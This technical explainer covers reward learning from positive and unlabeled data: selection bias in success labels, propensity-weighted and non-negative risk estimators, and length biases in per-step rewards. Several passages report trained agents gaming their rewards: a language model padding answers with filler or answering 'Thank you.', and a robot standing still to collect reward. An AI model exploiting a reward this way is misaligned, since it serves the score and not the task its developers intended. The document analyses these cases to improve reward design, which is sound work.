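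Absorbing states also leave the end of an episode as a clue about the task. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, an algorithm can solve some standard tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library therefore blocks discriminator-based methods from training on variable-length episodes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) takes the same precaution for robot reward models, turning off early endings in its simulations so that they don't reveal success.

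### The same arithmetic in language models

For a language model solving a math problem, an episode is one answer and its steps are steps of reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a reward for correct answers plus a learned score for each step. In one of its answers, the opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while filler at the end, such as an emoji or the single word "nothing", scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The reward model ranked the filler far below the reasoning, but every piece of filler still added to the total, which reached 146.42. This model solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers.

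One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. Another rewards differences between the scores of neighboring steps. Most terms then cancel in the sum, so a longer answer can't raise the total without limit. *ViStep-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work from images, rewarding each completed subgoal once instead of again at every later step. Neither reward model came from pseudo-negatives, but a discriminator with positive scores creates the same incentive to add steps.

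### Signs in the agent's behavior

An agent trained on a curved score is likely to avoid risky but better options and choose methods with mediocre, steady scores. It may also favor endings that the camera doesn't show clearly. Developers can check for this by grouping recorded trajectories by method and averaging both D and D/(1 − D) within each group. If the two averages rank the methods differently, the curve is affecting the choice. This check doesn't require knowing α, but scores near the top of the range must be accurate. For example, with α = 0.5 the ratio D/(1 − D) should never exceed 2, but a network that has memorized a labeled success and scores it 0.99 gives a ratio of 99.

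Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step should encourage stalling. The agent circles, waits or repeats itself until time runs out, which raises its total reward but not its success rate. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) stood still while facing its target because it received an orientation reward at every step. Language models pad their answers in the same way, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 from answers that repeat themselves without reaching the correct result.

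A negative constant should lead the policy to quit early, including by failing quickly when failure ends the episode. Shorter episodes combined with a lower success rate are evidence of this, and Jena and colleagues saw both for log D in the four-door world. Short episodes alone are not enough, since a competent robot also finishes fast. Quitting can have other causes. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a language model that learned to answer math problems with "Thank you." or nothing at all, because the reward model scored each step with no information about whether more would follow.

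A developer can tell a length bias from real learning by running the agent on two versions of a trivial task. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, and the agent can leave early in both. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *DERAIL* on three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third succeeded only when leaving was right.

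## When labeled successes are not typical successes

In the distortions described so far, the scores still ranked outcomes correctly, but that ranking depends on SCAR. When SCAR fails, a reward model can score the worse of two behaviors higher, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Under SCAR, every good example has the same propensity, or chance of getting a label:

e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = c for every x.

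Equivalently, labeled successes should have the same distribution of features as all successes. If a third of all successes are slow, about a third of the labeled ones should be slow too.

A weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR), lets e(x) vary with the features. Despite its name, SAR allows selection bias, provided the recorded features account for it. If a technician prefers to label quick successes, SAR holds as long as the reward model's inputs include how long each trajectory took. SAR fails if the technician goes by the sound of the motors and the recording has no sound. The survey by Bekker and Davis gives the example of sponsored search ads, whose position influences whether people click on them.

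### Two routes to the shelf

Suppose the robot can reach the shelf by two routes, and the data contain 500 trajectories of each.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 350 (q = 0.70) | 475 (q = 0.95) |
| Labeled successes | 210 (e = 0.60) | 95 (e = 0.20) |
| Naive score e·q | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The naive classifier scores route A more than twice as high as route B because people label successes on route A three times as often. If an agent starts out using both routes equally, training on this reward moves it to route A and lowers its success rate from 82.5 to 70 percent.

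Dividing by the average label frequency, 305/825 or 0.37, doesn't help. The rescaled scores are 1.14 and 0.51, in the same order as before, and 1.14 can't be a probability. Separately collected positives have the same problem. The ratio D/(1 − D), which gave the correct reward under SCAR, becomes e(x)q(x)/(cα), where e(x)/c measures how overrepresented behavior x is among the collected successes.

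The wrong model also scores higher on held-out labels. Ranking A above B gives an AUC of 0.64 against the labels, while the correct ranking, B above A, gives 0.36. Against the true outcomes, ranking A above B gives 0.28 and the correct ranking gives 0.72.

The order reverses whenever people label successes on route B less than 74 percent as often as those on route A (0.70/0.95). If the routes succeeded 95 and 90 percent of the time, a 6 percent difference in labeling rates would be enough to reverse it, although choosing the worse route would then matter less.

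### Why demonstrations are rarely typical

Demonstrations aren't a random sample of all the ways a task can succeed. An expert who always uses route A provides no examples of route B, so route B's propensity and score are both zero, however well it works. No reweighting can fix this, because there are no examples of route B to reweight. Kumagai and colleagues therefore require every kind of good behavior to have some chance of being labeled.

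Easy cases are also overrepresented. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labeled examples may be "easier to obtain or more obviously positive". Someone recording demonstrations may place the cup in the middle of an empty table, while the robot later has to find it among other objects. The way people search for examples adds another bias. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) points out that how an expert navigates the web affects which homepages they find and label. A technician who goes through robot logs from shortest video to longest will mostly label quick successes.

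Software can introduce the same bias. Bekker and colleagues describe programs that build databases of facts from web pages and keep only the facts likely to be accurate, such as those that many pages repeat. Similarly, a success detector with a strict threshold would label only the clearest successes.

A preference for conspicuous successes is less harmful than the other biases if e(x) never falls as q(x) rises, because the product e(x)q(x) then keeps the right order. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) relies on a similar assumption to learn a correctly ordered score. But the spacing of the scores still changes. If e(x) = q(x), the score is q(x)². A hidden placement that succeeds half the time then scores 0.25, while an open lift that visibly succeeds 30 percent of the time averages 0.30. The agent chooses the lift even though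 it succeeds less often, which is the opposite of the error that the curved score D caused under SCAR.

None of these works measured propensities for robot demonstrations. They give good reasons to expect a bias there but don't show how large it is.

### Weighting each label by its propensity

If the propensities are known, a developer can correct the training loss. A labeled success with propensity e represents 1/e successes, of which 1/e − 1 are in the unlabeled pool, where the naive method counts them as bad. Bekker and colleagues therefore count the labeled example 1/e times as good and subtract 1/e − 1 bad examples. Their propensity-weighted risk is

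R̂ = (1/n) Σ [ sᵢ ( δ₁/eᵢ + (1 − 1/eᵢ) δ₀ ) + (1 − sᵢ) δ₀ ],

where δ₁ is the cost of the model's score for example i if the example is good, and δ₀ is the cost if it is bad.

Each of the 95 labels on route B counts as five successes, which gives 475 successes. Subtracting 4 × 95 = 380 from the 405 unlabeled trajectories leaves 25 failures. The same calculation for route A gives 350 successes and 150 failures, so the estimates for both routes are correct.

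The correction is right on average for any model. A good example gets a label with probability e, so its expected cost is

e [ δ₁/e + (1 − 1/e) δ₀ ] + (1 − e) δ₀ = δ₁.

A bad example never gets a label and always costs δ₀. These are the costs that complete labels would give.

If e is the same for every example, the formula becomes the standard risk correction that assumes SCAR. Using 0.37 for both routes gives estimates of 568 successes on route A, which has only 500 trajectories, and 257 successes on route B. The total is still 825, so checking it would not expose the error.

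When the developer uses estimates êᵢ in place of the true propensities, the bias is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ (1 − eᵢ/êᵢ)(δ₁ − δ₀).

Only good examples contribute, since yᵢ = 0 for the rest. Underestimating a propensity causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true propensity is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 makes the factor 1 − e/ê equal to 0.5, while an estimate of 0.1 makes it −1. Low propensities also make the result noisier. Chance alone typically changes the number of labels on each route by about nine, which changes the estimated number of successes by about 15 on route A and 44 on route B.

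Sometimes the propensities are known because someone designed the selection. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, mention hospitals with a protocol for deciding whom to test. They also note that doctors may test both healthy and ill patients but store only the positive results. The propensity is then the chance of being tested and having a positive result stored.

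Robot labs may lose information in the same way. Suppose the technician watched 300 trajectories of route A and 100 of route B and labeled every success among them. If the technician chose them at random within each route, a record of what was watched gives the propensities, 0.6 and 0.2. It also shows that the 90 trajectories on route A and 5 on route B that the technician watched but didn't label are verified failures. The success rates are then 210/300 and 95/100, and no correction is necessary. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) covers the case where the exposure data come separately from the labels.

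### Why the labels don't determine q

Without such a record, the data show only the product e(x)q(x). Many pairs of propensities and success probabilities give the same product:

| Explanation | Route A (q × e) | Route B (q × e) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.70 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.20 | B |
| q and e swapped | 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.95 | A |
| Every success has a label | 0.42 × 1 | 0.19 × 1 | A |
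| SCAR with c = 0.5 | 0.84 × 0.50 | 0.38 × 0.50 | A |

All four explanations predict labels on 42 percent of the trajectories on route A and 19 percent on route B. More data would make those percentages more precise but wouldn't favor any of the explanations. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, point out that infinitely many such explanations fit, including the naive assumption that every good example has a label.

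A simulation in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) shows the effect of this ambiguity. It used 4,000 artificial patients with four features. Two features determined who would develop a condition, and the other two determined how soon it would be diagnosed. Half of the patients who would develop the condition had no diagnosis when the study ended. The naive classifier reached an AUC of 0.81, and a method that assumes SCAR reached 0.83. When the researchers specified which two features affected diagnosis, a method that modeled q and e together reached 0.90, as good as training on the true outcomes. When that method could use all four features for e, its average AUC was 0.57.

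The unrestricted method often swapped the two functions, so its propensity model predicted the condition and its outcome model predicted the diagnosis. When the diagnosis time didn't depend on the features, its AUC was 0.24, worse than chance, while the naive classifier's was 0.90. Modeling selection bias without further restrictions can therefore give much worse results than ignoring it.

### Assumptions that separate e from q

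One solution is to assume that the propensity depends only on certain known features. Suppose the technician's choices depended only on the route. Then every success on a given route had the same chance of being labeled, so SCAR holds within each route. The developer still needs some trajectories on each route that are certain to be successes, perhaps because the last frame clearly shows the cup on the shelf. If 60 percent of these are labeled on route A and 20 percent on route B, those are the propensities, and dividing the scores by them gives 0.70 and 0.95. Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of classifying web pages as commercial, where any page with a "buy" button is certain to be positive.

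This fails if the technician also preferred trajectories with a clear last frame. The estimated propensities would then be too high and the success probabilities too low.

Bekker and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that alternates between estimating how likely each unlabeled example is to be good and using those estimates to retrain both the classifier and the propensity model. They tested it on eight datasets with artificial selection bias and told it which features affected the labeling. It ranked examples significantly better than the naive classifier and two methods that assume SCAR. The naive classifier sometimes beat the SCAR methods, so a correction based on a false assumption can be worse than no correction. The SCAR methods are designed to accept the right share of examples, and they can reach that share by accepting the wrong ones.

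For a reward model that works from video, it may be impossible to tell which features affected the labeling. Weng and Engelhard had this problem with the health records of 33,137 children, which they had turned into lists of 256 abstract numbers. Instead of identifying those features, they used the timing of autism diagnoses, and a neural network that modeled the timing did best.

Another option is to restrict the shape of both functions. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that q and e are both logistic, meaning each passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. The paper proves that the products then determine the two functions, but not which is which. To tell them apart, it assumes that the features have larger total weights in q than in e. If the features affect labeling more strongly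 than success, the method returns the propensity as the reward.

Gerych and colleagues show that if the propensity can vary freely, it can't be identified even when some region of the data is certain to be good. It can be identified if the features always determine whether an example is good, so that q(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere. Any behavior with a nonzero labeling rate must then be good, and that rate is its propensity. But this condition fails when the robot's arm hides the cup. For uncertain outcomes, Gerych and colleagues instead assume that examples resembling failures are less likely to be labeled. In the two-route example, this assumption is false and makes route A look better, as does the assumption used by Kato and colleagues.

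Kumagai and colleagues criticize such assumptions as restrictive and instead require a confidence for each labeled example, which is the probability that an example with its features is good. Dividing the confidence by the labeling rate gives the correct weight for the label, 1/e, which is 0.70/0.42 = 1.67 on route A and 0.95/0.19 = 5 on route B. Even if the confidences are all too high or too low, the method still finds the best ranking as long as they are in the right order.

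Developers would have to ask annotators how often attempts like a given labeled one succeed. If they instead asked how sure annotators are that the particular attempt succeeded, people would answer close to 100 percent on both routes. The weights would then be 1/0.42 and 1/0.19, and the two routes would look equally good.

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) proposes a labeling assumption that is more general than several common ones and doesn't require estimating propensities. The paper reports better predictions and shorter running times than earlier methods. But the method still depends on an assumption about how people choose what to label, which can't be confirmed from the labels alone.

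### Testing for SCAR

A developer might hope to check SCAR before choosing a method. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test with three steps:

1. Train the naive classifier. Combine the labeled examples with the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the set is as large as the class prior α says the good class should be.
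2. Assign new labels at random within this set, at the same average rate as the real ones, and measure how much the newly labeled examples differ from the whole set. Repeat this 300 times.
3. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ from the whole set more than about 95 percent of the random ones do.

The researchers recommend measuring the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature separately. When SCAR was true, this version of the test kept false alarms within the intended 5 percent on all seven real datasets, but its ability to detect bias varied widely. When labeling depended moderately on one feature, it detected the bias in every run on a banknote dataset but in only 24 percent of runs on a breast cancer dataset. On an image-segmentation dataset where the clearest positives were moderately more likely to be labeled, it detected the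 bias in 6 percent of runs, which is about the false-alarm rate.

The test's main weakness is its first step, selecting likely positives by their naive score, which is justified only under SCAR, the assumption being tested. In the two-route example, the test would add all 290 unlabeled trajectories on route A before taking any from route B. Route A accounts for 69 percent of the labeled successes but only 42 percent of all successes, a gap of 26 points. In the set that the test builds, route A's share is 61 percent, which shrinks the gap to 8 points. With 305 labels the test could still detect that gap, but with a tenth of the data it would usually miss it.

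The test also requires a known α. In the two-route example, α = 0.825 rules out SCAR, which would require a success probability of 1.14 on route A. If α were unknown, SCAR with c = 0.5 would fit the labels perfectly and imply α = 0.61. Standard methods for estimating α assume SCAR, so an estimate from the same data may hide the violation. If the estimate is too high, the test often rejects SCAR when SCAR is true.

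Even a correct rejection of SCAR doesn't show which behavior people overlooked, and a developer who then switches to a method that estimates propensities may lose accuracy. Teisseyre and colleagues compared one such method with a SCAR method when SCAR was true. On a sample of CIFAR-10 images, the propensity method was 71.8 percent accurate, compared with 81.0 percent for the SCAR method, and took almost five times as long to train. The propensity method did slightly better on two of the other six datasets.

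Judging a small random sample is more informative. If someone watches 50 randomly chosen trajectories from each route, the expected number of successes is 35 on route A and between 47 and 48 on route B, and chance will very rarely reverse that order. The 305 selective labels can't identify the better route, and collecting more of them the same way wouldn't help. Random sampling does require a person to judge some failures, which PU learning was meant to avoid, but far fewer than complete labeling would.

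### Successes from a different population

Labeled successes can also come from a different population than the behavior the reward model must score. Suppose a lab has labeled successes and an unlabeled pool from an old gripper, but only an unlabeled pool from a new one, and the two grippers' successes look completely different. The new gripper's successes have zero propensity, so weighting can't help. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that learning is still possible if failures look the same in both unlabeled pools.

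Their method first uses PU learning on the old pool to estimate how likely each trajectory is to be a failure. Weighting the old pool by these probabilities turns it into a set of failures. The method then compares this set with the new pool, and whatever the old failures don't account for must be the new kind of success. The developer needs to know the share of successes in each pool, and the labeled successes must be typical of successes with the old gripper. The method therefore handles the change between grippers, but a biased choice of labels within the old pool needs a separate correction.

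Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 1 and 3 as the labeled positives, 5 and 7 as the new positives, and 0 and 2 as the negatives throughout. Their best version misclassified 3.1 percent of the images, compared with 30.9 percent for a standard PU method and 1.1 percent for a classifier trained on labeled data from the new population. When the positives hadn't changed, the standard method was slightly better. In a harder test, they trained on spam from 2005 and evaluated on email from 2007, where the legitimate messages had also changed. Their error rate was about 25 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the standard method and 0.6 percent for a classifier trained with labels from 2007.

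The assumption about failures is doubtful for an agent that is still learning. The robot may drop the cup early in training and later set it down too close to the edge of the shelf. The early failures don't include this new kind, so the method would count it as a success.

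## Estimating the error on bad behavior without bad examples

If SCAR holds, the labeled successes are a fair sample of the successes hidden in the pool. A developer can measure how often a reward model accepts known successes, use that rate to work out how many of the pool examples it accepts are successes, and count only the rest as mistakes. This estimates the error on bad behavior without any verified failures.

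The method works because the pool is a mixture. With two-sample data,

f(x) = α·f₊(x) + (1 − α)·f₋(x),

where f₋(x) is how common x is among failures. Suppose a developer labels every trajectory "bad" and measures the model's average loss R. The loss on the pool is then the same mixture of the losses on successes and failures:

R_u(bad) = α·R₊(bad) + (1 − α)·R₋(bad).

The subscript stands for the data (u for the pool, + for successes, − for failures) and the bracket for the label. The developer can measure R_u(bad) on the pool and R₊(bad) on the known successes, so subtraction gives the part that comes from failures. Adding the loss on successes with their correct label gives the corrected risk:

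R = α·R₊(good) + R_u(bad) − α·R₊(bad).

Suppose α = 0.4 and a reward model accepts 90 percent of the known successes and 45 percent of the pool. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the missed successes contribute 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The accepted part of the pool contributes 0.45, but 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of that must be successes. The corrected risk is 0.04 + 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.13.

Naive labeling counts everything the model accepted, 45 percent of the pool, as mistakes, although only 9 percent of the pool is bad behavior that it accepted. This would raise the model's estimated risk to 0.49, above the 0.40 of a model that rejects everything. The correction leaves the estimate for the model that rejects everything at 0.40 and correctly gives the first model a lower risk.

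### Which losses the correction allows

Counting mistakes works for evaluating a model, but training needs a loss that changes gradually with the score. Let t be the score, with positive values meaning "accept". The loss is ℓ(t) if the behavior is good and ℓ(−t) if it is bad.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, started from the case where every mistake costs 1. Each known success then counts as a mistake under exactly one of the two labels, so R₊(bad) = 1 − R₊(good) and the corrected risk becomes

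R = 2α·R₊(good) + R_u(bad) − α.

Apart from the constant, this is the naive objective with a weight of 2α on the known successes and 1 on the pool. The best classifier accepts x when 2α·f₊(x) > f(x), which by Bayes' rule means q(x) > 0.5. Any standard classifier that supports class weights can therefore find the right cutoff, as long as the developer knows α.

For a smoother loss, this shortcut requires the symmetric condition ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) = 1, which the popular hinge loss violates. In the scaled version that du Plessis and his coauthors used, ℓ(t) and ℓ(−t) add up to 1 for scores between −1 and 1, but to 2 for a score of 3. A confident, correct score on a success therefore carries an extra penalty, which grows with α. When they tested classifiers on telling handwritten 0s from 7s with α = 0.9, the one trained with the hinge loss accepted everything and had an error rate of 9.92 percent.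 The ramp loss, which is symmetric, reduced the error rate to 1.78 percent.

Symmetric losses can't be convex (bowl-shaped), so training may get stuck in a poor solution. The same researchers' *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoids this by keeping all three terms of the corrected risk. Each known success then contributes ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t), and each unlabeled example contributes ℓ(−t). If the loss is convex and that difference equals −t, the objective is convex for models linear in their parameters.

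The difference has to be a straight line because it is an odd function, so reversing the sign of t reverses the sign of the result. As *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) points out, an odd function can be convex only if it is linear. The 2015 paper proposes the double hinge loss, which meets the condition and matched the accuracy of the non-convex method with much less computation.

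With a neural network, the training objective is not convex whichever loss is used. For a reward model, a more important difference between losses is what the score means after ideal training. In the table, z is the score t for good behavior and −t for bad behavior.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) = 1 | ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) = −t | What the ideal score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | yes | no | whether q > 0.5 |
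| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | yes | no | whether q > 0.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | no | no | whether q > 0.5 |
| Double hinge | max(0, (1 − z)/2, −z) | no | yes | whether q > 0.5 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | no | yes | q itself |
| Squared | (1 − z)²/4 | no | yes | q itself |

With the logistic loss, the corrected risk is smallest when 1/(1 + e^(−t)) = q(x), so the model's output is the success probability and can serve directly as a reward. With the sigmoid loss, the best output is 1 when q(x) is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. Suppose a hidden placement succeeds 70 percent of the time and an open lift 90 percent. The sigmoid loss gives every hidden placement a reward of 1, while the open lift averages only 0.9, so the agent chooses the worse method. This can happen even when the risk estimate is exact and the loss is fine for a classifier.

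### When the estimate falls below zero

An error rate can't be negative, but the estimate R_u(bad) − α·R₊(bad) can be. If 40 percent of the pool is good, and a flexible network accepts every known success but only 30 percent of the pool, the estimated error on bad behavior is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. A model that accepted all successes would accept at least 40 percent of the pool, so this network has learned to recognize the particular successes in the training set instead of success in general.

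Training makes this worse because it minimizes the estimate. A network that memorizes every label accepts all the known successes and rejects the entire pool, which gives a corrected risk of −0.40. That is the lowest possible value when the loss is 1 per mistake, yet the network's true risk is 0.40, the same as for rejecting everything. Under the logistic loss, the corrected risk has no lower bound, because each known success with score t contributes −t and the network can keep raising those scores.

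Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained models to recognize even handwritten digits, the positives, from 100 labeled and 59,900 unlabeled images. The unbiased estimate caused no trouble with a linear model. With a neural network, the estimated risk on the training data kept falling and became negative, while the risk on test images rose.

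### The non-negative estimator

Their remedy replaces the estimated error on bad behavior with zero whenever it is negative:

R̃ = α·R₊(good) + max{0, R_u(bad) − α·R₊(bad)}.

Networks train on small batches of data, so Kiryo and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm:

1. Shuffle the known successes and the pool, and split both into batches.
2. For each batch, compute r = R_u(bad) − α·R₊(bad).
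3. If r is at least −β, where β is a chosen tolerance, take an ordinary training step that lowers the full corrected risk.
4. If r is below −β, take a step that raises r, scaled by a chosen factor between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until training ends.

Replacing r with zero, as the formula does, only stops the network from lowering r further. Step 4 also undoes some of the memorization. In the example with r = −0.10, it pushes the network to accept more of the pool or to score the known successes less confidently.

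The tolerance β allows for sampling noise in a single batch. When α = 0.4, a batch of 100 unlabeled trajectories has fewer than 40 successes almost half the time, and r is then negative by chance even for a perfect classifier. Kiryo and colleagues nevertheless set β to zero in their experiments and didn't scale down the reverse step.

The estimator overstates the risk on average, because it is never lower than the unbiased estimate and sometimes higher. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier that makes some errors on bad behavior, this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. For the classifier with a risk of 0.13, 100 known successes and 1,000 unlabeled trajectories, a bound of this type limits the chance of a negative r to less than 0.2 percent. The bias is larger for better classifiers. With the same data, a perfect one has an average estimated risk of about 0.006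 instead of 0. This bias is small enough to accept for an estimate that memorization can't push below zero.

Experiments tested the method with deep networks on four datasets, using 1,000 labeled positives in each. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four, and the non-negative estimator fixed the problem. On three datasets, the non-negative estimator also beat ordinary training with the same positives plus a few hundred true negatives, and it matched that training on the fourth.

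The non-negative estimator became a standard starting point. Xu and Denil used it with the logistic loss to train reward models for robots. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) criticizes both estimators for penalizing negative examples too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on them but adapts the loss to imbalanced classes and to positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

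### What "unbiased" covers

"Unbiased" means that the risk estimate for a fixed classifier is correct on average over many possible datasets. Any single estimate can still be off. With 100 known successes and 1,000 unlabeled trajectories, chance typically moves the estimate of 0.13 by about 0.03. The guarantee also doesn't cover the network that training selects, because training minimizes the estimate and can favor networks whose estimates are too low by chance.

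Even for a fixed classifier, the estimate is unbiased only if SCAR holds, α is correct, and the formula matches how the data were collected.

Suppose SCAR fails because people mostly labeled quick successes. A reward model accepts 90 percent of the labeled successes but only 60 percent of all successes, along with 15 percent of failures. It accepts 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 33 percent of the pool, so the corrected risk is 0.04 + 0.33 − 0.36 = 0.01, while the true risk is 0.25. The non-negative version raises the estimate only to 0.04. The propensity-weighted risk handles such cases, but it requires the probability that each success gets labeled.

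The class prior α has to come from outside knowledge or a separate estimate. If a developer uses 0.2 when the truth is 0.4, the formula gives the same risk, 0.2, to a perfect classifier and to one that rejects everything. Du Plessis and his coauthors show that learning fails whenever the assumed α is half the true value or less, because missing a success then leaves the risk unchanged or even reduces it. Smaller errors matter less. Kiryo and colleagues tried values between 80 and 120 percent of the truth and found that guessing too low did more harm than guessing too high. On one image dataset, the highest value gave the best results, perhaps because a larger α triggers the protection against memorization more often.

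### When labeling removes successes from the pool

The formulas so far assume two-sample data. In a single pool, labeling removes successes from the unlabeled part, which leaves it with a smaller share of successes than the whole pool. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch internal label shift in their 2025 benchmark of PU methods.

In the running example, one third of the remaining pool is good instead of 40 percent. A clear success is then three times as common among the known successes as in that pool, so the two-sample formula α·f₊(x)/f(x) gives it a probability of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

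The risk estimate fails in the same way. A perfect classifier accepts all the known successes and one third of the remaining pool, so its estimated risk is 0.33 − 0.40 = −0.07. The non-negative algorithm wrongly treats the negative value as a sign of memorization and pushes the classifier away from the correct answer. More labels increase the error. With 360 labeled successes, only 6 percent of the remaining pool is good, and the perfect classifier's estimated risk drops to −0.34.

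To fix this, Wang and colleagues put the labeled successes back into the pool when computing R_u(bad), so each one counts both as a known success and as a member of the pool. Without this step, the classifier from the first example, which accepts 90 percent of successes and 15 percent of failures, accepts 270 + 90 = 360 of the 900 remaining trajectories, so the two-sample formula gives 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.08. With the 100 labeled successes back in the pool, it accepts 450 of 1,000, and the estimate is again 0.13. During training, each batch must contain labeled and unlabeled examples in the same proportions as the full data, or the combined batch won't represent the population.

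Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk had already proposed the same change for the non-negative estimator, and they note that it takes one line of code. They tested it on single pools of 1,000 examples from 18 datasets. On handwritten digits with 90 percent of positives labeled, accuracy was 99.2 percent with the change and 67.8 percent without it. But when only 10 percent of positives were labeled, the unchanged estimator did slightly better on seven of the nine image datasets.

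The single-pool formula also does harm when the data are two-sample. On a collection of text messages, it reduced accuracy from 89.9 to 40.7 percent at the highest labeling rate. It makes the pool term too large, so the algorithm doesn't detect when the correct estimate has dropped far below zero.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on image datasets, with two ways of dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into good and bad. The results below come from models they selected using only positive and unlabeled data, by an estimate of accuracy:

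| Data | Estimator | Accuracy without → with fix | AUC without → with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first division | unbiased | 80.2% → 85.9% | 0.887 → 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10, first division | non-negative | 82.0% → 85.5% | 0.926 → 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, second division | unbiased | 66.2% → 77.2% | 0.765 → 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10, second division | non-negative | 74.3% → 77.7% | 0.862 → 0.848 |
| ImageNette, first division | unbiased | 71.1% → 75.0% | 0.822 → 0.841 |
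| ImageNette, first division | non-negative | 75.6% → 76.5% | 0.866 → 0.839 |

Accuracy improved in every row, and most for the unbiased estimator. The non-negative estimator's AUC fell slightly each time, so the fix improved its cutoff but not its ranking. When Wang and colleagues instead selected models by how well the models ranked positives above unlabeled examples, its AUC changed by at most about 0.01 in either direction. With the fix, the accuracy of another method, Dist-PU, fell from 73.5 to 72.6 percent on the second division of CIFAR-10.

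The fix may therefore help little if a developer needs only a ranking, but it is necessary if the developer uses the scores as success probabilities. Giving the same clear success a reward of 1.2 in one pool and 6.4 in another is wrong even when the ranking is correct.

### When an unlabeled pool beats verified failures

The correction estimates the error on bad behavior indirectly, from the known successes and the pool. A developer with verified failures can measure it directly, but a small number of failures gives a noisy measurement. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, worked out when the indirect route has the better guarantee. With n₊ known successes, n_u unlabeled examples and n₋ verified failures, PU learning has the tighter bound on its error if

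α/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − α)/√n₋.

The right side reflects the noise in measuring the error on failures directly, and the left side reflects the noise in the two measurements that replace it.

For α = 0.4, with 100 known successes and 1,000 unlabeled trajectories, the left side is 0.072. PU learning then has a better bound than training on the same successes and up to 70 verified failures. With unlimited unlabeled trajectories, PU learning has the better bound as long as there are fewer than 225 verified failures.

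The advantage depends heavily on α. If 80 percent of the pool is good, four verified failures are enough to give ordinary training the better bound. Failures contribute little to the total risk in such a pool, and the correction estimates their contribution by subtracting one large number from another. Unlabeled behavior therefore becomes a poorer substitute for verified failures as an agent improves.

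The condition compares upper limits on the errors rather than the errors themselves. It also assumes a symmetric loss, a known α and a model of limited flexibility. Kiryo and colleagues argue that this last assumption is critical and that very flexible networks can violate it. Under these assumptions, the condition predicted experimental results well. In one simulation with 45 positives, 5 negatives and α = 0.5, the formula puts the crossover at about 45 unlabeled points, and the measured error rates crossed near that number. Tests on nine benchmark datasets with small samples also broadly agreed with the theory.

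### Adding a few verified failures

Developers who have some verified failures don't have to choose between the two approaches. Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, combined them in a weighted average:

R = (1 − η)·R_PN + η·R_PU.

Here R_PN is the ordinary risk from successes and verified failures, R_PU is the corrected risk, and η is a weight between 0 and 1. If failures are plentiful and successes scarce, an analogous risk replaces R_PU, using failures and the pool to estimate the error on successes.

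Sakai and colleagues derive the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance when the pool is unlimited and the loss is symmetric. For α = 0.4, with 100 known successes, 20 verified failures and equally variable losses in both classes, this weight is about 0.84. The combined estimate then has 30 percent of the variance obtained from the labeled examples alone. Its variance is about 8 percent lower than with PU learning alone, so most of the gain in this example comes from the pool.

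The method was compared with five other ways of using unlabeled data on 16 datasets, with 10 or 50 labeled examples and 300 unlabeled ones. It was the best or statistically tied for best in 23 of the 32 cases, compared with 13 for the strongest competitor. The combined risk estimate is also less noisy, which makes it easier to tell which model settings are better.

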